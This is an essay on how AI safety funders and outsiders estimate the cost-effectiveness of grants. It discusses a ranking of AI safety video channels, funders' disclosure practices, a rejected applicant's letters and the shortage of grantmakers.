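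According to Trazzi, the 17 million views that the study listed for the Future of Life Institute's podcast were for the institute's whole YouTube channel, and about 12 million of them came from three videos about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. The podcast itself had about a million. Abramovitch confirmed that he had used the whole channel and said he was waiting for the institute's own figures. If the $500,000 he had entered was the cost of the podcast alone, he had divided the whole channel's views by only the podcast's budget.

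Publishing the estimates exposed all these errors, but fixing them took longer. In the discussion, Abramovitch confirmed only one change to the spreadsheet, the addition of *Writing Doom*, a short film about superintelligent AI. A reader, William Kiely, had estimated it at 228 viewer-minutes per dollar, using the film's $20,000 prize as a stand-in for its cost. The film-maker sent numbers, and Abramovitch added the film without quality weights two weeks after Kiely first asked.

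### Whether an hour is worth thirty times two minutes

Other readers accepted the data but disputed the formula. Jeff Kaufman would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one. Under the formula, the hour-long video scores higher, with 240 million minutes watched against 200 million for the short one. Kaufman argued that the study ranked longer videos above very short ones because of its choice of unit, and that the data couldn't support that ranking.

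Abramovitch wasn't sure about Kaufman's choice, but he was fairly sure he would take 5 or 6 million hour-long viewings over the 100 million two-minute ones. Kaufman's preference implies that an hour is worth less than 25 times as much as two minutes, and Abramovitch's implies that it is worth at least 17 to 20 times as much, so the two barely disagree. The formula puts the ratio at 30. Abramovitch agreed that value grows a little more slowly than length, but he thought the difference was too small to matter.

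Dickens thought it was large, because the hundredth minute someone watches probably matters far less than the first. He copied the data and ranked the channels by views per dollar, then by the geometric mean of views and minutes. His figures also imply a ranking by minutes alone. None of the three rankings uses quality weights.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Rank by views | Rank by minutes | Combined rank |
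|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok | 217 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| AI Species | 35 | 3= | 2 | 2 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 3= | 4 | 3 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 7= | 7 | 8 |
| Trazzi's YouTube | 7 | 7= | 6 | 7 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

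Nine of the ten channels move by at most two places, so a donor choosing among them hardly needs to resolve the argument about length. Trazzi's TikTok channel moves from last to first. His corrected viewing data would raise it to about sixth when ranked by minutes, but its rank would still depend mostly on how much a short view is worth.

Advertising prices offer some evidence on that. Spartz said that advertisers and sponsors pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short video than for a view of a long one. Among long videos, though, his 40-minute video earned about $7 per thousand views and his ten-minute one about $4. This suggests that very short videos are worth much less per view, but that among longer ones, value doesn't rise in proportion to length. These prices are only a rough guide, because advertisers pay to reach people likely to buy things, and Spartz makes long videos himself.

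A reader called lilly made the more basic objection that viewer-minutes are like the number of bed nets a charity hands out, while donors want to know how many cases of malaria the nets prevent. Trazzi gave emails to politicians as an example of a result that could be counted. A video by a small channel called Siliconversations urged viewers to email their political representatives, and about 80,000 views led to 2,000 emails. A joint video by Rational Animations and the advocacy group ControlAI produced far fewer, although Rational Animations is a much bigger channel. But ranking channels by emails could miss slower effects, such as a viewer changing careers years after a video first interested them in AI safety.

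The scores also measure only past results. AI in Context, which 80,000 Hours produces, ranked near the top because of one successful video. Dickens suggested giving less weight to the scores of channels with few videos, much as Karnofsky's beer website does for beers with few reviews. Chana Messinger, who works on the channel, expected its next video to do worse, and it did. 80,000 Hours later put the cost of an hour's viewing at $0.11 for the first video and $0.39 for the second, or about 550 and 150 viewer-minutes per dollar. Part of the gap arose because the first video had been online for longer. A donor who had used the first result to predict the second would have overestimated it by a factor of about 3.5, although the second video still produced many times more viewing per dollar than advertising would have.

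Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates, objected that the method compares a new channel's first year with an older channel's whole history. Abramovitch had left out future growth on purpose, because every creator would argue that their channel was about to grow quickly. He had also left out channels that had failed. Jamie Harris, who works on grants at the EA Infrastructure Fund, pointed out that those channels should count if the question is whether to fund videos at all.

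### Weights that depend on values

Qm depends on the donor's preferences, so no correction can settle it. In Abramovitch's example, a donor who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety, and thinks a call to pause AI is half as good, should give a video calling for a pause a Qm of 0.5. A donor with the opposite preference should do the reverse. With a public spreadsheet, each donor can enter their own weights.

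The other quality weights depend partly on facts. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a 12 and Rational Animations' audience a 4. He had asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched, and everybody mentioned Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of him. Trazzi thought people named Miles because he was the earliest and shows his face on camera. Surveying recent recruits about what they watched before joining the field could test both explanations.

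Trazzi also rated his own YouTube channel at 2.7 overall, compared with the study's 0.2. He pointed out that advertisers pay high prices to reach his viewers and that he had met people in the field who first heard of AI safety on his podcast. Neel Nanda agreed that 0.2 was unreasonable for such a specialised channel, but thought 0.1 might be fair for TikTok. When Trazzi gave the TikTok clips 0.9 for fidelity, Nanda objected that most people there are scrolling idly. After seeing that Abramovitch had given a serious podcast only 0.5, Trazzi halved his own figure. Abramovitch defended the weights he had published.

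Chen was more confident in the ranking than in the value of a quality-adjusted minute, and said that perhaps they should have asked how much grantmakers would pay for one. A 1x grant on the future-improvement scale averts one micro-doom for about $830,000. For that money, a channel that produces 200 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar would produce 166 million of them, so it is a 1x grant if that many minutes avert one micro-doom. The study gives no reason to think the true number is higher or lower, so a funder can't use it to decide whether to pay for videos or for an auditor.

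### Publishing first and correcting later

Trazzi objected to the process as well as the numbers. Before publication, he had told Abramovitch that the draft lacked important data, offered to help, and suggested a delay, which Abramovitch refused. Chen replied that waiting for everyone would slow the work too much. Chen and Abramovitch together had about a quarter of one full-time post for the project, so they preferred to publish often and take corrections in public. They had been working on it for a couple of weeks, or about 20 hours at that rate.

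Their policy made sense for Miles, who had missed Abramovitch's messages and sent his records only after he saw the study. It made less sense for Trazzi, who was already in touch and willing to help. Waiting briefly for him would probably have prevented the largest known error in the ranking.

Several readers found uses for the study. Harris thought it would be a useful comparison for some applications to his fund. Nick Laing said he would rather give to AI in Context than to Rational Animations, even if AI in Context's later videos did only a tenth as well as its first. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles about AI risk in newspapers, calculated that his group had produced 254 minutes of reading per dollar before any quality adjustment, though he warned that his readership figures might be too high. Nobody reported moving a grant because of the study, and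 Abramovitch hadn't wanted it to cause large shifts in funding.

Abramovitch had planned to cover podcasts, books and articles next, and eventually to compare training, policy and research, but no sequel had appeared by April 2026. He has since said that his job at Mechanize, an AI start-up, leaves him very little spare time, and that he spends much of that time on animal welfare.

### Nottingham's attempt at a ranking

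In *'GiveWell for AI Safety'* (2025), Lydia Nottingham spent about 20 hours trying to estimate what an additional donation to various AI safety nonprofits would achieve. There were more than 50 of them, so she first had to narrow the list. She put groups trying to stop companies from releasing dangerous systems under "guarding", groups making the systems themselves safer under "robustness", and groups that help others do either in a third category. Dividing them into technical and policy groups didn't seem natural to her, since an organisation that tests models and one that lobbies for safety standards may both be guarding.

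She then focused on robustness groups whose plans addressed AI far more capable than people. She found 13, six of which were publicly asking for donations. She was "pretty unsure" how to rank those six and left them unranked.

The groups Nottingham chose were especially hard to rank. She picked this research partly because outsiders find it hard to judge, which would make an evaluation more useful, whereas Abramovitch and Chen had picked videos because they are easy to measure. Much of the research is theoretical, and there is no equivalent of a view count to show whether a theory will help control a system that nobody has built yet. She relied on what she could easily find online, which for a small new group may be little more than its own appeal for money and the fact that it hasn't raised enough elsewhere.

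When large funders haven't funded a group, a donor may worry that they looked at it and turned it down for good reasons, but the group may never have applied. Nottingham could see that Open Philanthropy had funded one group on her list, Timaeus, some months after Manifund supported it, but not why it hadn't funded several of the others. More hours of reading wouldn't have told her why, though a few emails to the groups might have. She thought that with 100 hours of work she would have written something quite different.

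One reader asked whether she knew of Sempere's 2021 evaluations, which were missing from her list of earlier work. Like Abramovitch and Chen, she had started more or less from scratch.

More recently, FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has published forecasts of what particular AI safety grantees will achieve. These give the chance of success rather than the good done per dollar, but people can check them later. One forecast counts Forethought, a research group, as successful only if two official documents from governments or leading AI companies cite its new work as a basis for action by December 2028. FutureSearch regards this strict test as the main obstacle, because official bodies seldom credit outside research groups whose work they use. Forethought could therefore influence several policies and still fail the test, so a donor who used the forecast as the probability of success in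 a cost-effectiveness estimate would probably undervalue the grant.

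## What funders calculate, what they disclose and why they keep the rest private

Nottingham couldn't tell from public information why Open Philanthropy hadn't funded several of the groups on her list. A funder's staff know the reasons for such decisions, and some also make the calculations that she, Abramovitch and Chen tried to make from public information. Outsiders rarely see either the reasons or the calculations.

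### What each funder works out

In May 2025, Coefficient Giving published sample calculations for grants on tuberculosis, lead paint, fundraising and chickens. It doesn't seem to have published one for an AI grant since. Even in global health, its staff weigh a BOTEC alongside the applicant's leadership and track record, and any benefits that are hard to model.

Coefficient's AI teams apply some measure of return. In May 2026 Scott Alexander named five well-known safety groups that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million, and asked why they still lacked it. Muehlhauser, replying as lukeprog, gave several possible reasons, including that the extra spending might do some good but not enough to clear Coefficient's "ROI bar", the return on investment it requires. He didn't say how high the bar is or how staff estimate a return.

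Coefficient's staff also write down forecasts. According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, they began recording the probabilities behind their decisions, especially grant decisions, in early 2016 and published a review of the forecasts' accuracy in June 2022. Outsiders therefore know roughly how accurate the forecasts are as a group, but not what staff predicted for a particular AI grant.

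Longview Philanthropy gives donors a written report on each grant it recommends. The report includes quantitative predictions, the strongest argument against the grant and a plan for checking its progress. Longview sends the reports on its private funds straight to the donors, which lets it support confidential projects.

Longview let one outside evaluator read some of its internal documents. Townsend (2023) wrote *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* for Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to donors. Giving What We Can had started the fund and written its public reports, so he wasn't fully independent. He admired the reasoning and the network of expert advisers. But forecasts were optional, and Longview checked them only when it renewed a grant. Townsend looked up the results of one older grant himself and found that the grantee had done at least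 as well as Longview predicted.

Longview had no set measure of a grant's benefit and no fixed funding bar. Staff ranked their options informally and funded those at the top. They said they made few enough grants to keep track of them this way, and that maintaining a formal measure would take time away from finding and checking grants. By 2025, a Longview employee had described cost-effectiveness estimates as part of its method. Longview may have become more quantitative, or its staff may estimate some grants without putting them all on one scale.

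At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager guessed in 2023 that colleagues made an explicit back-of-the-envelope calculation (BOTEC) for 5% to 20% of grants. The share was low partly because each manager often handled similar applications and didn't need to repeat the calculation. Another manager had made BOTECs for whole classes of grant, such as independent researchers or websites, and then mostly applied rough rules of thumb to each application. A third more often compared an application with a grant that was only just worth making. If that grant cost $40,000 and an applicant wanted $120,000, the manager would ask whether three of the smaller grants would do more good. A manager can decide this way without producing a number that others could check.

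The fund did record a score. The manager in charge of an application rated it from −5 to +5, other managers could add their own ratings, and the fund made the grant if the average passed a threshold. The threshold was usually between 2.0 and 2.5 and later rose to 2.9. Such scores rank applications but don't measure how many times better one is than another. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* recommended the fund but found that its managers, who had struggled to keep up with a large rise in applications, needed to record more of their reasoning and record it better.

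The managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing the fund. A new team at its parent organisation, EA Funds, could have taken over the name. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the old fund's record mostly reflected particular people's judgement, so the new team should earn its own reputation. More written estimates might have helped the managers pass on some of that judgement.

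The successor fund promises to be more open. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes it as "transparent by default" and sets out plans for quarterly reports that assess impact and explain a representative selection of grants. The team said the first would appear before the end of 2026. If a grantee needs privacy, the fund will leave the grant out of its public database but include it in the totals. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* page says an outside evaluation is likely in early 2027, once there are grants to assess.

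The Survival and Flourishing Fund's algorithm, the S-Process, doesn't require anyone to estimate cost-effectiveness. In the version that Lightcone Commons uses, evaluators rank projects by priority, and funders choose which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give each. Evaluators submit the same kind of list whether they spent days on a model or went by instinct.

Manifund publishes the application itself, and regrantors add comments on why they chose to fund it. Chen estimated in 2024 that an application contains about 70% of what the grantmaker knows, which gives an outsider a good start on building an estimate.

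### How much they explain in public

In *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy's large grants*, Grilo (2024) counted the paragraphs that Open Philanthropy had published by 17 February 2024 about the largest grant in each of its 30 areas. The grants averaged $14.2 million, and the explanations averaged 2.5 paragraphs. Twenty-three of the explanations were a single paragraph, so the other seven must have averaged more than seven paragraphs each. He left out standard lines, such as the investigator's name, and counted a bulleted list as one paragraph.

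Grilo also compared other funders:

| Funder | Usual public explanation of a grant in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Manifund | A few paragraphs, plus the application |
| Open Philanthropy | One paragraph for most of its largest grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | About as long as Open Philanthropy's |
| Future of Life Institute | About as long as Open Philanthropy's |
| Long-Term Future Fund | One sentence |
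| Founders Pledge | One sentence |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | A few words |

The table slightly overstates how much Longview disclosed, because Longview had only 12 write-ups on its website and had probably made more grants than that. It may also slightly understate Open Philanthropy's disclosure, because Open Philanthropy explained the strategy behind its grants on separate pages for each area.

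Linch Zhang, who was working at EA Funds, objected to judging funders by the length of their grant explanations. He thought a better test was how much donors knew about a funder's work. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers had explained every grant in detail in an earlier round of only 27. By then the fund was making about 200 grants a year, and Zhang would have had to write most of the explanations himself.

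Larger grants need more explanation. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000, and a sentence is a reasonable explanation for a grant of that size to a student. The grants in Grilo's count were more than 300 times as large, and a paragraph is very little explanation for $14 million.

### Why Open Philanthropy stopped explaining every grant

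Open Philanthropy used to aim to disclose much more. In an early blog post, first published on GiveWell's blog, it concluded that openness was demanding but worthwhile. Staff found that writing for the public made them check their own thinking, and grantees who read the drafts often corrected important points. Readers could also trace the reasoning behind any surprising claim through the footnotes.

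In September 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* that Open Philanthropy staff had stopped writing in detail about every grant. They would still write about many grants in detail, and would normally list the date, amount and recipient of the rest. He thought GiveWell should explain nearly everything because it exists to advise the public, but that Open Philanthropy, which existed to give money away well, could share its main reasoning without defending each decision.

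One reason for the change was that the arguments had become too long to publish. Karnofsky had spent more than 70 hours, with help from many colleagues, on two posts explaining why risks from advanced AI were a good cause for a philanthropist. The posts still gave only an outline, because so much of the argument came from long conversations with experts. Staff got most of their useful criticism from specialists and seldom got any from general readers, who couldn't see the full case.

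The 70 hours went into a case for the whole cause, which a funder needs to make only occasionally, so they are weaker evidence against publishing short calculations than they first appear. A calculation for one auditor can take the probability of takeover as an input. The point about criticism has held up better. The people under evaluation found many of the mistakes in Sempere's work and in the YouTube study, and a funder can show those people a draft without publishing anything.

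Karnofsky also worried about grantees in political fights. If a funder explains in detail why it supports a lobbying group, the group's opponents can work out what it will do next. Sometimes even the recipient's name and the amount would reveal too much, so Open Philanthropy would withhold them until it had decided how to explain the grant. He also mentioned harassment and the risk of being misunderstood, since work on AI could make the funder look alarmist to some people and obsessed with technology to others.

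Open Philanthropy's farm animal staff used to publish grantees' applications, with permission. When the *Guardian* applied for money to cover factory farming, the meat industry used the published application as evidence that the newspaper was biased and just wanted the money. Publication also made applicants less frank, or forced them to write a second version for the public.

AI safety groups have richer opponents now than they had in 2016. The group that spent $7.6 million against Alex Bores might learn a lot from a funder's estimate of which bills were most likely to pass, so funders have a good reason to keep some policy calculations private, at least until the fight is over. That reason is weak for a grant to study deception in AI systems, because no one gains much by knowing the plan.

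The last part of the 2016 explanation described a change in who wrote about grants for the public. Grantmakers had written a single document that recommended a grant to colleagues and explained it to the public. They then began writing only for colleagues, and other staff prepared any public version. This gave grantmakers more time for grants but made each public write-up an extra job. The write-ups also became much less useful to the funder, because staff who wrote them after a decision could no longer improve it. A BOTEC that staff already use to decide on a grant avoids part of this problem, because it contains both the thinking and the arithmetic.

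### Criticism of small errors

MathiasKB, a reader replying to Grilo, wanted Open Philanthropy to publish its internal analyses, but thought readers first had to become "high in criticism, but low in judgement". He predicted that after publication somebody would find factual errors in one of them. Others would call the work irresponsible and demand to know why the funder hadn't answered, and a post calling for reform of the whole movement would soon cite the affair as an example of incompetent leadership. MathiasKB had seen some of the analyses and thought they were pretty good. He didn't consider errors a scandal, and said that if nobody could find any, the staff must be spending far too long on each analysis.

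Other readers cited GiveWell's record in reply. Critics question details in its spreadsheets, and it has revised its estimates many times and dropped whole programmes when new evidence came in. People still trust it, probably more than they would if they couldn't see the spreadsheets. In its 2023 checks, Giving What We Can found mostly minor problems in the substance of GiveWell's reasoning, though it thought GiveWell explained that reasoning poorly in places. Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* reported that GiveWell had kept up its standards and become easier to follow.

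This is only partly reassuring, because GiveWell spends far longer on its models than anyone would spend on a BOTEC. Founders Pledge's global health fund is a closer comparison. It required each grant to do at least ten times as much good as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. In *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators*, Whitfield and Hoeijmakers (2024) checked three of the fund's BOTECs and found errors and poorly justified guesses that could bring the results below that bar. The researcher in charge of the fund had also just left. They decided not to recommend the fund, although they thought it might well be as good as GiveWell's funds.

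Matt Lerner, the research director at Founders Pledge, called the check very thorough and said it would help his team improve, but he disagreed with its conclusion. The fund makes many grants of $50,000 to $200,000, and he thought time was better spent finding the next grant than perfecting those estimates. Several of the fund's early grantees had later won support from GiveWell or other donors, which he considered better evidence than the state of the spreadsheets. Rosie Bettle, the researcher who had left, said most or all of the errors were hers, though she doubted that all of them were really errors. She worried that demanding this much rigour would push funders towards making only large grants. Whitfield replied that rough calculations would have been fine if they had used cautious inputs and still cleared the bar.

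The exchange was courteous, and nobody called for resignations. Founders Pledge did miss out on a recommendation and a possible share of Giving What We Can's own fund, which seems fair because the errors could have changed whether a grant qualified. Whitfield and Hoeijmakers were professionals who had asked for the documents and discussed them with the fund, so commenters on an open forum might still be harsher.

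Keeping quiet doesn't prevent criticism either. People argued fiercely over Open Philanthropy's support for Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford used as a conference venue, before the funder had published even a paragraph about it. They had no analysis to discuss, so they mostly discussed the price.

Zhang thought the Long-Term Future Fund already explained itself better than almost any other funder in the movement outside global health, and he wondered whether this made it an easier target. A funder that publishes alone can look more careless than others whose mistakes nobody sees. The early post on Open Philanthropy's blog described a similar disadvantage with grantees, who found public write-ups so unfamiliar that senior staff on both sides had to discuss them at length. Staff thought the work would be much easier if even a moderate number of funders published write-ups.

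### Secure funding and a small audience

When Trazzi asked why nobody published estimates for AI safety charities, Chen answered that Open Philanthropy and Longview had little incentive to. He said they could show their analyses to their own donors and would get the money whether or not they published, while publishing could only cause them trouble. Chen has some interest in saying this, because his own organisation competes with them partly by being more open, but his description of the incentives is hard to fault.

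Grilo drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. A public row might badly hurt a charity that depends on many donors, but Open Philanthropy got most of its money from a billionaire who largely shared its strategy, so it could withstand criticism. Both may be right, since a funder with secure money has little to lose or gain by publishing. Most of the benefit would go to other people, such as donors who could support the same groups and applicants who could avoid writing hopeless proposals.

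In September 2025 Claire Zabel wrote that AI safety probably had far fewer small and medium-sized donors who would respond to published estimates than global health did. Open Philanthropy's farm animal staff gave a similar reason for keeping their write-ups short. They expected few people to read longer ones, and most of those readers couldn't direct much money. Longer explanations would probably be worth writing if they could improve the giving of many individual donors.

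The audience has grown since then. Some of the other funders that Coefficient advises have billions to give, as lukeprog noted in May 2026, and employees of AI companies are joining them. A donor with a billion dollars can learn Coefficient's views through private advice, but might still want to compare its estimate with Longview's or have someone with no stake in either check both. People who want to give $20,000 a year are below Longview's minimum for personal advice.

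Even professional funders don't always know one another's reasons. In his reply to Alexander, Muehlhauser said that a group might be short of money because it wanted donors other than Coefficient, because its plans had grown since its last grant, or because his staff hadn't had time to look at it again. But he knew specific things that made him pessimistic about some recipients of Survival and Flourishing Fund money, and he wondered whether grantmakers with more time and context would have made the same choices. Another reader suggested that he tell the fund which explanation applied to which applicant.

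An outsider can't tell whether a group lacks Coefficient's support because staff judged it weak or because they haven't reviewed it yet. A published estimate would remove that doubt only for groups that received a grant. Private conversations between funders could do more for the other groups, and would be safer than publishing when the information is about someone's conduct.

### Estimates that go out of date

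Zabel's point that AI safety changes quickly is also an argument against publishing estimates, because each one informs fewer decisions than an estimate for bed nets would.

She is right that this lowers the value of publishing. It also lowers the value of a private estimate, but a funder still has to decide on the grant, and the estimate only has to be good enough on the day of that decision. If the estimate is published with its inputs, a reader a year later can replace any that have changed. Coefficient's own statin estimate needed three corrections after little more than a year, even though tuberculosis changes slowly compared with AI.

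An old estimate is also useful because readers can compare it with what happened. If a funder wrote in 2024 that a new group had a 30% chance of getting a law passed, readers in 2026 can look up whether the law passed. One such result proves little, but fifty would give a donor some idea of how far to trust the funder's next estimates.

Trazzi had said he would ideally like a comparison with GiveWell's charities, which Zabel added raises hard philosophical questions about the far future. Funders could instead compare AI safety grants only with each other, as the micro-doom and future-improvement units allow.

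### Judging colleagues in a small field

Chen's other explanation was that AI safety is a tight-knit field where opinions about people and projects spread by word of mouth, and that few people can evaluate grants well. Those who can need a thick skin to publish criticism of people they know.

Funders have a more practical version of this worry, because being frank about their own results means judging their grantees too. The early post on Open Philanthropy's blog describes grantees negotiating over a single write-up for weeks or even months. Staff let organisations comment on drafts and withdraw private information, and seldom published anything that made a grantee very uncomfortable. They feared good organisations would otherwise refuse to work with them.

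A grantee can accept a paragraph that mentions "some uncertainty about leadership", but may find it humiliating to see its grant listed at 1.2 times the funding bar next to a rival's at 20 times. It might also lose staff or other donors over a difference well within the estimate's error. Publishing wide ranges would reduce the harm, though probably not the embarrassment.

Politeness also affects what funders do publish. Townsend found that staff at Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund had considered the case against nearly every grant whose internal reasoning he could read, but the public reports left that case out. He blamed Giving What We Can, which had written the reports, and advised Longview to be more even-handed when it took over writing them. If estimates went through the same process, the inputs that make a grantee look weak would be the first to be cut.

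Word of mouth also serves some people much better than others. Someone working in Berkeley or London may hear that a group's founder is difficult or that its best researcher has left, while a donor elsewhere reads only the favourable public report. Grantmakers also often know the applicants personally. When the Long-Term Future Fund's managers said they would distribute most of its remaining money themselves, a reader pointed out that many recipients would probably be their friends and former colleagues. He accepted this as inevitable in such a small field and asked only that everyone recognise it. Written reasons would at least let others check whether friends' projects had to meet the same standard as everyone else's.

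### What a rejected applicant learned

In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe published the rejections that his lobbying group, the Center for AI Policy, had received from several large AI safety funders. Rejected applicants rarely share such letters. Green-Lowe believes the funders made a serious mistake, and he was asking readers to press them to change, but he sent his essay to the five largest funders a week before publishing it so that they could correct the facts.

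Open Philanthropy's letter was the most informative. Staff admired the group's thinking on policy and saw some progress in its contacts with policymakers, but doubted its political skill. They found its lobbying record better than they had first thought, but still not strong enough. The group was a 501(c)(4), an American nonprofit that can lobby more freely than a charity but whose donors usually get no tax deduction. Open Philanthropy said it set an "especially high bar" for such groups because money for them was scarce and several others were doing great work.

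Longview wrote that it had finished several other investigations and spoken to its most reliable donors. It said AI policy had more promising opportunities than those donors could fund, but called the group's work good and offered to consider it again. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard letter saying it had too many applications to give feedback. Macroscopic Ventures said only that it had talked to its advisers and decided against a grant.

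The Survival and Flourishing Fund shared anonymous comments from its recommenders and allowed one round of questions. One recommender admitted that they were not a Washington insider and relied mainly on what people there had said. Another said they had found more excellent policy groups than there was money for.

Green-Lowe complained that none of the replies contained a score or a standard he could have aimed at. He wanted to know how many meetings with officials, press mentions or edits to bills a funder expected for $2 million. If he had known in 2023, he might have changed the group's work or told the funders that he couldn't deliver what they wanted. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, in which applicants knew in advance how many points each criterion was worth. Open Philanthropy published criteria for its AI governance grants, including track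 record and cost-effectiveness, but it weighed them "holistically", and he couldn't tell how much each had counted.

Green-Lowe is a little hard on Open Philanthropy, which told him specifically and rather bluntly in its letter that it valued the group's policy drafting much more than its lobbying. But he couldn't learn how far the group had fallen short, and a rough estimate would have helped. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the funder's bar was 5x on the future-improvement scale. Averting a micro-doom costs about $830,000 at 1x, so a $2 million grant would have to avert about 12 to meet that bar. If staff had estimated ten, he might reasonably have cut his budget and applied again. If they had estimated half a micro-doom, he would have known to stop, or to dispute the assumption that made lobbying look so unpromising.

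He couldn't have answered the same question with the kind of points system he had used before. Such a system can rank two lobbying groups by their meetings and press mentions, but whoever sets the points for a meeting must first decide how much lobbying is worth compared with research, which was the main thing he and the funders disagreed about.

Still, funders have understandable reasons to say little. To write a frank letter, a funder has to tell capable people that they are bad at part of their job, and may have to rely on opinions that others gave in confidence. The recipient can dispute every line, and answering takes time the funder could spend on another applicant. Green-Lowe's decision to publish the letters has probably made funders less willing to write longer ones.

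Some funders may not have had an estimate to share. Longview promises its donors predictions for the grants it recommends, but its staff might make them only after deciding in favour of a grant. In 2023 Townsend saw only one case of Longview thoroughly investigating a grant and then not funding it. Even if funders had published an estimate for every large grant they made, Green-Lowe wouldn't have received one for his own group. But he could have compared what they expected from the policy groups they chose instead with what his own had done.

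## Who could make the estimates, and what their time costs

If funders published an estimate for every large grant, much of the work would fall to grantmakers, who would then have less time to find and approve grants. That lost time would matter much more than the salaries spent on the estimates, because funders say they already can't hire grantmakers fast enough.

### What an estimator needs

An estimator needs to know the field well. Judging the invented auditor, for example, requires knowing which companies already let outsiders test their models and who else is trying to do the same job. Hazell, who spent two and a half years as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, found that a grant can look obvious to someone who has worked in an area for months but not to the executive who has to approve it.

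Judging people matters too. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to the programme that became MATS, then a student side project. It had no permanent full-time staff, and its first cohort had five participants. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. An estimator in 2019 would have had almost no track record to use, so the estimate would have depended on their opinion of the students. Coefficient picked this example because it went well, so it doesn't show how often such opinions are right.

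Estimators also need to be calibrated, so that things they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. People become calibrated by finding out when they were wrong. Green-Lowe argues that AI policy grantmakers can't learn this way, because nobody will know whether a catastrophe is coming until it is too late to change the grants. That is true of the final outcome, but a grantmaker can find out within a year or two whether a new group hired the staff it promised or whether a bill passed. A funder testing candidates should give them all the same questions because, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, even a perfect record on easy questions means little.

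Someone in Nottingham's position, working from websites, also lacks private information about grants. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, listed confidential knowledge of grantees and their results among the advantages of working at Coefficient. Hazell says many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to describe.

The people with the best information may also find it hardest to criticise a grantee they expect to work with for years. An outsider has fewer of these ties but may hope to win a grant from the same funder. Dividing the work may therefore be easier than finding one person with every strength. For instance, a grantmaker could supply the confidential facts, and a colleague who has never met the applicant could choose the probabilities.

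### Would most people's numbers mislead them?

The adviser who proposed the future-improvement unit thinks most people choose inputs so badly that their errors would affect their conclusions more than any real difference between grants would. The adviser claims to choose inputs well in many cases but doesn't try to prove it. The adviser sees the skill as related to forecasting and trading, and thinks learning it takes a long period of putting numbers on everything, arguing about them and removing the big contradictions.

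Sempere's experiments give this view some support. His participants were researchers, yet some contradicted themselves badly, and Sempere himself made a slip in his GovAI estimate. People with less practice would presumably do worse.

The same researchers, however, ranked the work they valued in fairly similar orders, so their numbers contained some information. Splitting questions into parts also helped MacGregor and Armstrong's participants with some questions but not others. Coefficient's grant staff have made reasonably calibrated predictions, which suggests that people can learn at least part of the skill on the job.

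None of these studies compared the grants people choose by calculation with the grants they choose by instinct, which is the comparison the adviser's claim is about. Someone who can't tell whether an auditor has a 2% or a 20% chance of working is just as uncertain if they don't write a number down. But the number can do harm if it makes them or their readers too confident. A funder could test the adviser's claim by giving old applications to two groups of recruits, asking only one group to calculate, and comparing both sets of choices with what the applicants later achieved. For now, the evidence is a good reason to have practised people make the estimates and to publish wide ranges, but it doesn't show that most people would choose better without numbers.

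### The case that grantmakers are scarce

Muehlhauser made the strongest public claim about the shortage in May 2026, while recruiting for Coefficient. Posting as lukeprog, he wrote that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He said that if Coefficient hired one fewer person, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. He added that when a strong candidate turned down an offer, the post often stayed empty, and that hiring rounds routinely ended with fewer hires than planned.

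Hazell had described the same problem in March. He regularly saw Coefficient turn down or delay proposals that might have met its standard for funding, because nobody had time to assess them properly. By his quick count, the programme staff working on catastrophic risks doubled between 2019 and 2022 and grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 over the next three years. He thought funding was growing quite a bit faster, and that Coefficient had probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly. He was about to join another funder, so he had an interest in attracting people to the work.

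Scott Alexander couldn't see how this fitted with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose temporary recruits mostly choose groups that seem good and short of money. He argued that Coefficient could do the same if this approach works, and that if grantmaking is too hard for it to work, the fund may be doing harm and should stop.

Muehlhauser replied that the two funders mostly do different work. As far as he knew, the fund's recruits only respond to applications. Coefficient expected to put most of its new staff time into strategy and active grantmaking, in which staff identify a gap, design a project to fill it and look for a founder. Active grantmaking takes far more time per dollar than responding to applications. Another reader, Julia Wise, noted that Coefficient had already funded almost all of the five groups Alexander had named, most of them within the past year.

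This answers only part of Alexander's objection. Temporary recruits could surely do some of the rechecking of grantees that Muehlhauser's staff had no time for, leaving permanent staff free to look for founders.

### Twenty-eight workers per grantmaker

Marcus Abramovitch, who had worked on the YouTube study, doubted that there was a shortage. He extrapolated an earlier count of the field to about 1,400 full-time workers and assumed 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. If a typical organisation has ten staff, that is fewer than three organisations per grantmaker. Many of the 1,400 work for AI companies or governments and don't need grants, and many grants are renewals that should take little time.

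A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio didn't settle the question, because a better comparison would count the people who could work on AI safety if somebody funded them. Renewals also take time when grantmakers help a group plan or make important hires. For example, one of the grantmaker's colleagues had worked closely with Heron AI Security on a list of urgent problems in information security and on new programmes to address them.

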